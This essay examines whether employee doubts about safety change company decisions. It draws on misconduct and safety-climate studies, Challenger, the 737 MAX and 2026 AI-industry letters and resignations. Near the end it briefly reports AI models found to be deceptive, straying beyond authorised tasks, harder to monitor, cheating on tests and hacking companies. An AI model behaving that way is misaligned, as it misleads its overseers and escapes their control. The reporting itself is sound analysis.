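Studies of employee reviews and safety surveys are closer to the case of an engineer who states a doubt without supporting details, because they use employees' impressions. They test whether a manager could learn anything from those impressions, not whether managers listen to them.

Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, used anonymous reviews from Glassdoor, a website where staff describe their employers. According to Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*, the data covered more than 4,000 listed companies from 2008 to 2016 and a vocabulary of over 11,500 words. Campbell and Shang looked for words that were more common in reviews of companies that later broke the law than in reviews of similar companies that didn't. They combined the word counts into a risk score and tested it on data they hadn't used to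 build it.

The score improved predictions even after the researchers had allowed for a company's size, performance, industry, press coverage and earlier violations. It was most useful for predicting longer-term risk, especially at companies with little history of misconduct, and it tended to rise before whistleblower complaints. Good Jobs First, whose database of corporate violations the researchers used, quotes some of the words that indicated risk, including "bureaucracy", "favoritism", "hostile" and "strict". None of these words describes an offence, so staff can reveal something about a company's conduct without disclosing any incident.

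The result is still a correlation, and the score ranks companies without showing that any one of them has done wrong. The timing of reviews also matters. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* reports that staff lower their ratings after a company's misconduct becomes public and keep lowering them, so negative reviews written after a scandal can't be counted as predicting it.

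Safety researchers have the same difficulty with surveys of "safety climate", meaning how staff perceive their employer's safety policies and practices. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined earlier studies and separated those that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them afterwards. Past injuries predicted a group's safety climate better than safety climate predicted future injuries. Workers who have seen a colleague hurt naturally think less of their employer's safety.

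By contrast, an earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found that climate correlated more strongly with later injuries (−0.33) than with earlier ones (−0.22). Beus and colleagues criticised her for mixing individual opinions with the shared views of groups. Even the larger correlation means climate accounts for only about 11% of the variation in injuries. Of the topics in these surveys, workers' view of management's commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor. Neither meta-analysis can establish cause, and newer studies often can't even show whether the climate or the injuries came first. For example, Shabani, Moen and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries*, collected both kinds of data from 321 Tanzanian production workers in one cross-sectional study.

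Such surveys also go out of date quickly. A four-year study of 42 chemical plants, described in Safety+Health's *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says*, found that the surveys predicted incidents best within a month and hardly at all after four months. An AI company that changes its models every few months shouldn't rely on a staff survey from two releases ago.

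### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers reconstructed a telephone conference held the evening before the launch.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the joints. The rings were forecast to be below freezing. Thiokol at first recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature of any previous flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the reasoning, and Thiokol's team left the call to confer. Roger Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager then told the vice-president of engineering to take off his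 engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching.

Boisjoly told the commission that it had been "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. He said this reversed the usual practice of requiring engineers to show that a launch was safe. The change matters when evidence is incomplete, because a 30% chance of losing the crew would be ample reason to wait for warmer weather but not proof that the launch would fail. An AI executive who asks a doubting engineer to prove that a model is dangerous sets the same standard.

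The Marshall managers did not accept the warning, and nobody told NASA's most senior launch officials about Thiokol's first recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

Hindsight makes the engineers' case look clearer than it was that evening. The 53°F flight had the worst leak of soot past a seal, but managers pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked too. The engineers had compared only flights with damage. When the commission later added the undamaged ones, it found that all four flights at 63°F or below had seal damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be less than one in 200. The figures were available before the launch,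 but the commission had the benefit of hindsight in choosing which ones to plot.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to treat seal damage as normal because the shuttle had returned safely each time. She disputed the idea that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. On her account, they rejected the warning because it lacked the kind of evidence they were used to accepting. Better data might have persuaded them, but expressing doubt more strongly probably would not have.

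### Surveys and messages before the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of the House transportation committee reported that several earlier concerns had gone unheeded for different reasons.

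In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The concern was specific and correct, and it came more than a year before the aircraft was approved, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design. Boeing's chief engineer for commercial aircraft later told a congressional hearing that its engineers had considered the question and judged that the design met the safety standard, so the company had received the concern but answered it wrongly.

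Boeing also surveyed the employees who approved parts of its designs on behalf of the FAA, the American aviation regulator. In November 2016, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Their answers were opinions about working conditions and couldn't direct anyone to MCAS, but they gave Boeing good reason to doubt that its staff would speak up about a flaw.

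The same month, the MAX's chief technical pilot told a colleague in a private chat that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator, and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. The FAA did not see the exchange until October 2019. His lawyers said he was describing a faulty simulator, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud. He had been talking to a friend, so no decision-maker had a warning to assess.

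In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, emailed the head of the 737 programme to say he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. He asked the company to pause production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. He got a meeting, but production continued. Although the first crash came four months after his email, the official investigations focused on MCAS, the sensor and the crews' response, and did not establish that the factory problems he described were the cause. Pierson has continued to argue that production faults contributed.

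Inquiries make such messages look more predictive than they are, because investigators search a company's files only after a disaster. The House committee collected some 600,000 pages. Suppose, with invented figures, that a search this thorough would find alarming messages in 95% of aircraft programmes that end in disaster and in 80% of those that don't. If 5% of programmes end in disaster, finding such a message raises the probability of disaster only from 5% to 6%. Inquiries also miss the warnings that managers acted on, because no one investigates an accident that didn't happen. We therefore can't estimate from two disasters how often doubts get lost, though they can show how it happens.

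### What helped a warning, and what didn't

These experiments isolate the effect of only one feature that might get a warning heeded, a named sender. The evidence for the other features comes from correlations and individual cases, and there are counter-examples for each of them.

Auditors and investigators find a report more credible when it has a name on it. A name was not enough at Thiokol, where the objectors were recognised experts talking to people who knew them. Unnamed sources can also be useful, since anonymous reviews predict misconduct and Google's managers responded to an anonymous betting price. An engineer who stays anonymous may get much of the same credibility if an outside body confirms that she has read the evidence and lets the recipient question her.

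Specific claims are easier to check, which is why most of the companies Soltes contacted asked for details. But specific claims are also easier to attack. Thiokol's limit of 53°F rested largely on one flight, and the managers' criticism of that number distracted from the broader and correct claim that cold was dangerous. If the engineer gives a figure, she should also say how much of her concern would remain if it were wrong.

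It also helps if several people reach the same doubt independently. Beus and colleagues found that past injuries were more closely linked to a group's shared view of safety than to individual workers' views, probably because averaging their views removes some personal quirks. But Boisjoly and Thompson were interpreting the same flight records, so the second objection added little evidence to the first. More reports can also make each one less persuasive. *Whistleblower Protection*, by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), describes a laboratory experiment in which protecting whistleblowers increased reporting, but claims without merit weakened the incentive for participants playing prosecutors to investigate. The experiment does show cause, though in a simplified game about factual allegations.

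The recipient's duties also matter. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) studied whistleblower lawsuits accusing companies of defrauding the US government. Companies with weaker governance were less likely to open an internal investigation and more likely to retaliate. This is another correlation, drawn from cases that had already reached a regulator. A duty to reply leaves a record of who knew about the doubt and why they dismissed it, but it doesn't guarantee a change of course. Pierson found this at his meeting, as did the nuclear inspector Michael Peck when a panel rejected his objection in writing.

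Thiokol's engineers made their final objection after NASA had put the shuttle on the pad and set a launch time, so agreeing with them meant an immediate and visible delay. But Boisjoly had warned in a memo six months earlier that a seal failure could kill the crew. Thiokol set up a task force, the shuttle kept flying, and by October one of the engineers involved had written a memo that began "HELP!" Early warnings are easy to postpone because they don't force an immediate decision. The engineer at the AI company would do best to raise her doubt early and ask for an answer before a particular decision, such as the approval of the risk report.

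## What AI companies and governments did after staff signalled doubt

AI company staff have publicly signalled doubt many times, mostly in the second half of 2026, but it is rarely clear whether this changed a decision. In the table, the link between a signal and a decision is "documented" if the decision-maker named the signal or replied to it, "claimed" if someone else says the two are connected, and "only sequential" if the decision simply came after the signal.

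| Date | Signal | What came next | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Twelve former OpenAI employees ask to file a brief against its plan to end non-profit control | In May OpenAI keeps the non-profit in control, citing talks with two state attorneys general and civic leaders | Only sequential |
| February 2026 | Five of 16 Anthropic staff decline at first to call a dangerous capability "unlikely" | Anthropic contacts them and reports that nobody believes the model has it | Documented |
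| 28 July 2026 | Staff publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse it | Documented |
| | | Both companies pause some training | Claimed |
| | | State legislators call for a pacing agreement on 3 September | Only sequential |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Members of Congress call for new laws, and New York City's council speaker asks him to testify | Documented |
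| | | Three senators unite behind one bill | Claimed |
| July to September 2026 | The letter and Coxon's resignation | Companies sign a White House accord in late September | Only sequential |
| October 2026 | David Robinson explains why he left OpenAI | Anthropic's chief executive proposes new laws in November | Only sequential |

A documented reply doesn't prove that anyone heeded the signal, because the decision-maker may have been planning to do the same thing anyway.

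### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It adds that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

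A copy of the first day's list, posted online as *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The total reached 1,293 two days later, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the blogger Willison. CNN put it at nearly 1,400 in early September, so most of the growth came in the first week.

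Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) calls the signatories "verified". The organisers, the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, do not appear to have explained publicly how they checked where people worked. One OpenAI employee is listed only as "Roon", a well-known online pseudonym. In a post quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Roon reported signing with a real name, which the organisers then replaced. The organisers may also know who the 267 anonymous signatories are, in which case those people are relying on a promise of confidentiality.

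On the letter's first evening, the AI researcher Andrew Trask used headcounts from LinkedIn to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google's AI division. The headcounts are rough, and many people may not have seen the letter yet, so the missing names are not evidence of disagreement.

### What a signature reveals

A signature on this letter is weak evidence that the signer doubts any particular safety claim, because the signers held different views. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a careless slowdown could do more harm than good. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's course "insane and suicidal".

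According to thezvi, the letter was deliberately vague because more explicit wording would have attracted fewer signatures. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that it played down the danger. An escrow agent who offers every depositor the same text faces a similar choice, because vaguer wording attracts more people but gives the recipient less information. Even if every signatory was sincere, a director at the engineer's company could not use the letter to decide whether the "very low" rating in the company's latest risk report was sound.

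The letter let staff see how many colleagues shared a general worry. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it would help create "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. An engineer who has seen hundreds of colleagues sign may be less afraid of being the first to object to something more specific.

### Whether the letter changed anything

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within a day or so, but they already agreed with much of it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's language. So the endorsements don't show that staff changed their employers' minds.

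The request was also easy for executives to support, because it was for a government to prepare restraints that would apply to every company. In other letters, staff have asked more of their employer. In April 2026, hundreds of Google's AI researchers urged the company to refuse classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). If Google had agreed, it would have given up business that its rivals could take.

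Meta declined to comment on the pacing letter, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the same day Meta's chief scientist signed the letter.

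Nolan (2026) makes the strongest claim for the letter's influence, writing in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training "partly in response" to it. Altman gave a different reason, saying by 30 July that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause. OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, so its pause was brief or partial.

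On 3 September five state legislators behind AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) used the phrase "pace the frontier" but did not mention the staff letter. The legislators may have taken the phrase from the letter, but the reason they gave was reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies.

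Later that month Amodei called for the industry to slow development of its most advanced models and said Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators. Altman endorsed the plan. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing. Under the proposal, governments could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. The title echoes the staff letter, but he had signed that letter himself, so outsiders cannot tell whether his staff persuaded him or he already agreed with them.

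Senior staff can also express doubts without stopping their own company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in early September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same week, and its documentation describes the model as harder to monitor.

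### Two resignations that revealed no secrets

Jacob Coxon, 27, one of the July signatories, had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because neither company was "acting responsibly". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing because they trusted no rival to behave as well as Anthropic.

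The posts quoted in news reports contain no test results, internal documents or details of unreleased models. Coxon did disclose what his colleagues believed, writing that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Anthropic would have had trouble calling this a secret because its chief executive had repeatedly warned of catastrophe, though a company could argue that staff conversations are confidential.

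Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported him by name. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

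In a follow-up post, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged the concern but gave present models little chance of gaining such power. His fear about the next ten years is compatible with that rating, so a decision-maker who read his 10% as disagreement with the report would have misunderstood him. A CNN story carried in KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* also misreported his figure as under 10%.

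*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sumsub's *US Lawmakers Urge AI Safeguards After Researcher’s Warning* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass an AI "kill switch" bill, but he had already linked that bill to the July letter. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill. However, Hajdari (2026) reported for Euronews that a push in Congress to ban superintelligence was under way before Coxon left. His posts probably brought attention to legislators who had already begun this work.

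New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council was considering a package of AI safeguards. At a hearing, legislators can question a former employee and compare his answers with the companies', which a social media post doesn't allow.

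David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his departure in an essay for The Atlantic at the start of October. A news report reposted in *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (LampLighter, 2026) quotes parts of it. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that this was becoming more dangerous as its models grew more capable. His example, the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, was already public. He wanted AI companies to adopt the redundancy and slow planning of nuclear power plants.

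Robinson's criticism is closer than Coxon's to a doubt about a safety claim, because it concerns how carefully the company works. Readers could also check it against public incidents. But it doesn't identify a model or rating to review, so a regulator would still have to ask him or OpenAI where to look.

### The charge that warnings help the companies

Anthropic replied to Coxon that it had "always been transparent" about AI's benefits and risks, and that its models had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. It could say this without disputing anything he had written, because a company that already calls AI dangerous can present a worried employee as evidence of its openness.

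Some sceptics suspect that warnings of catastrophe are advertising, because they make AI products seem powerful. Coxon denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt". Others think large companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the executives who had signed the July letter "could just stop", since "it is their company".

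*The MisAnthropic Statement*, issued as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors and staff. Soares, one of the signatories, thinks the danger is real, so the accusation doesn't depend on the warnings being false.

Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the July letter, answered in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026) that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He is probably right about them, but a sincere warning can still benefit an employer. A more useful test is whether a company would want its staff to say the same thing even if it were untrue. A company plausibly would want that of a general call for international rules, so such a call gives outsiders only weak evidence. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence is harder to explain as marketing,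 because it undercuts the company's main claim to be the careful one.

Doubts about a particular rating help the company even less. If the engineer says she distrusts her employer's published rating of a model it is selling, sceptics will struggle to dismiss her doubts as publicity.

### The White House accord

In late September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce them in court. Koch et al. report four commitments, including one to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

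Staff had been warning about AI for months, and Koch's article presents the accord as the administration's answer to growing public fears, but this doesn't establish that the staff warnings influenced it. In August, before Coxon resigned, the White House had discussed with several companies voluntary reviews of models before launch. The Hugging Face breach and the companies' own lobbying are at least as plausible causes as the staff warnings. The White House does not appear to have publicly credited the July letter.

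The accord also differs from the signatories' request, which was for the government to help build tools that could slow AI development across countries. In the accord, the companies promised to let outsiders examine their work. Outside evaluators could still make staff doubts more useful, because they can ask for the evidence behind those doubts. But two days after Brockman signed, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been its contact for an evaluator. This gave staff reason to wonder how freely they could talk to evaluators.

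### A model held back by its test results

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

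None of the staff signals in the table has such a direct link to a decision about a particular model. Test results have an advantage because a company can decide in advance which score is too low. If the model fails, executives who want to launch it have to explain why they are ignoring their own standard. Few companies have said what they would do if 15% of a risk report's readers rejected its rating. Executives can also repeat a test they distrust, but they can only ask a doubting engineer for her reasons, which she may not be free to write down.

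But GPT-6 Astra shows that a worrying measurement doesn't always stop a launch. According to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, it was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it could build better controls. OpenAI released the model in September anyway. The company may have judged its new safeguards good enough, but that would itself be an opinion about what the measurement required.

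People's opinions also affect which tests a company runs and what counts as a pass. Jain, who explained the failed tests, had already said publicly, by signing the July letter, that the world might need a way to slow AI down. Her views, or her colleagues', may have made the standards stricter. An engineer who can't persuade executives to accept her doubt may have more success asking them to run a specific test and agree beforehand what result would delay the launch.

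### Named and anonymous, alone and together

Only one of the five current employees who signed the 2024 right-to-warn letter gave his name, while about 76% of the first-day signatories of a July 2026 letter gave theirs. This is poor evidence that staff have become braver, because signing the later letter openly was much safer. The earlier letter criticised the signatories' employers, while two of the largest employers supported the later one.

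Anonymity doesn't seem to have made the comments much blunter. An unnamed Anthropic employee wrote that colleagues were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four", but Edwards-Appell used stronger language under her own name. News reports focused on the senior signatories, and the anonymous signatures mainly added to the total.

Coxon signalled doubt both as part of a group and alone, so his case allows a rough comparison of the two. In July he was one of more than a thousand signatories and attracted no particular attention. When he resigned six weeks later, he reached a huge audience and was invited to testify. He had also said much more and given up his job, so acting alone can't fully explain the difference. CNN called him relatively junior and reported that his posts gained attention after Hubinger, a more senior colleague, confirmed them.

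A lone resignation can attract attention, but it reveals very little about how many colleagues agree. The letter showed how many people agreed with it, but not what they thought of any model. A staff survey about a specific safety claim could show how many staff doubt that claim, though they would need more protection to answer honestly than they needed to sign a letter their chief executives supported.

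### The doubts that never become public

Most doubts that change a decision probably never become public. If an engineer tells a director that she distrusts a rating and he orders another test, neither has a reason to tell a newspaper. People who resign in protest or write open letters have usually tried quieter methods without success.

Public signals alone don't show how often AI companies act on staff doubts. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff raise 100 doubts inside their companies in a year. Managers act on 40 of them, and ten of the 60 people whose doubts they reject go public. An outsider would see only ten rejected doubts and might conclude that managers never listen, even though they acted on 40%. The public record would look the same if managers had acted on only five doubts and ten of the other 95 people had gone public.

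The comparison between opinions and test results has the same problem. OpenAI can announce that a model failed its tests without mentioning who insisted on running them. Companies also have good reason to publicise a doubt they agree with, as they did in July, and to keep quiet about one that embarrasses them.

Staff have won public attention, official endorsements and replies from legislators without revealing secrets. But in none of the cases in the table has a decision-maker publicly said that a doubt expressed without supporting facts led them to change a risk rating or delay a model. OpenAI more clearly changed course in 2024, when it backed down over its exit agreements, but journalists had obtained the contracts by then, so the change followed a disclosure.

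These cases can't show how often staff doubts lead to action or which channel works best. To find out, an outside evaluator would need to see every doubt that staff raised before a company's release decisions, including doubts that managers accepted, and what the company did about each. The company could restrict the evaluator to publishing totals, which wouldn't reveal the doubters' names or reasons.
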